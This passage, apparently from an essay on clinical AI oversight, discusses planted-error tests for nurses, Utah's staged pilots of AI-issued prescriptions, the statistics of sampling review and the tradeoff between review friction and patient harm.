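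Planted errors can show whether reviewers notice bad advice. In a flight simulator experiment published in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots shut it down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The mammography experiment described earlier also tested people with planted errors.

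Hospitals could run these tests regularly with simulated patients, so that nobody comes to harm. The tests should include correct recommendations that look odd as well as wrong ones that look plausible. A nurse who rejects everything unusual would catch many planted errors, but would also override good advice. If the tests appeared during a real shift, a nurse might also mistake a strange but genuine case for a test and react too slowly.

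A published rule would also let testers plant ethical errors. If the hospital has decided that severe pain should move a patient up one level, testers can plant a ranking that ignores severe pain. This would show whether nurses notice departures from the hospital's values, but not whether those values are right.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator can gradually reduce how much people review AI advice as evidence builds up, instead of changing how they review it. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not seen a doctor (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

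The system uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose from a list of approved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it does not cover severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
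2. In the next stage, which has a limit of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The pilot's task is a cautious choice. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that people can't undo, but a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates their skin. Responsibility is also clearer than usual. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. It also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and specifies that the state is not endorsing the technology.

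The reviews can detect more errors if the physician checks more prescriptions. The table assumes that the physician recognises every error. The weekly sample of 20 is an invented figure.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance of finding at least one error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Highest plausible error rate if the physician finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 14% |
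| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |

If checks on 100 patients found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Checking 500 prescriptions would almost certainly reveal a common problem, but would probably miss one that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. A single weekly sample would reveal little, but several months of samples would reveal more if the system stayed the same. An update could introduce a new fault and make the earlier results less relevant.

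Physicians will also miss some errors, especially if they see the AI's choice before making their own. If they noticed only half of the errors, the chance of finding one that affects 1 in 100 patients within the first 100 patients would fall from 63% to 39%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but agreement is better evidence when clinicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

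Even physicians who read the sample carefully would miss some problems. The weekly review covers prescriptions the AI has issued, so it would not include patients the system wrongly turned away. The original record also would not show a bad reaction a week later. The company could contact some patients afterwards and add planted cases to test both the AI and the physicians.

An earlier pilot in Utah, begun in January 2026, uses the same approach for more serious treatments. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then examine a random sample of about 10%. If ten patients received a wrong renewal after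 the initial checks, the sample would have a 35% chance of missing all ten.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, as the state acknowledged in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous under such plans. That is a loss if the continuous review was good, but a physician who reads 20 cases properly may learn more than one who approves 500 at a glance. The main drawback of sampling is that it finds mistakes only after patients have received the drug.

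Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also raises legal doubts about Nolla's system. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needed federal review, and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

### When friction costs lives

All these remedies except staged autonomy add work, and in an emergency department that can hurt patients. Thirty extra seconds for each of 200 patients a day would take 100 minutes of nursing time, and some very sick people would wait longer. The extra steps can also make decisions worse. If software predicts deterioration better than nurses do, a design that encourages nurses to trust themselves will lead some to reject correct warnings, and patients may die. Everett and colleagues' results give this objection some support, since the physicians who saw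 the AI's advice first did better on the decisions that mattered most.

The objection is strong when the question is factual. If a hospital's software reliably identifies sepsis sooner than its nurses do, the hospital would do better to send the alarm straight to a doctor and check a sample of alarms afterwards than to make nurses answer three questions before calling one.

But better predictions don't settle how much pain should count against risk. A hospital could therefore slow the nurse down only when that judgement changes the order of patients. The panel could approve a range of acceptable weights for pain and risk, and the software could rank the patients using each of them. If the man with the fever came first every time, the nurse would take him through at once. If the order changed, the nurse would see both rankings and choose between them. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues think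 AI agents should stop and consult a person when a request is ambiguous enough to need it.

The deaths still matter under this reply. If a panel gave more weight to pain and more patients deteriorated in the waiting room, the panel would have to defend that choice to their families. A panel that counted only deaths would also be making a value judgement, and would have to explain it to the woman who spent six hours with a broken wrist.
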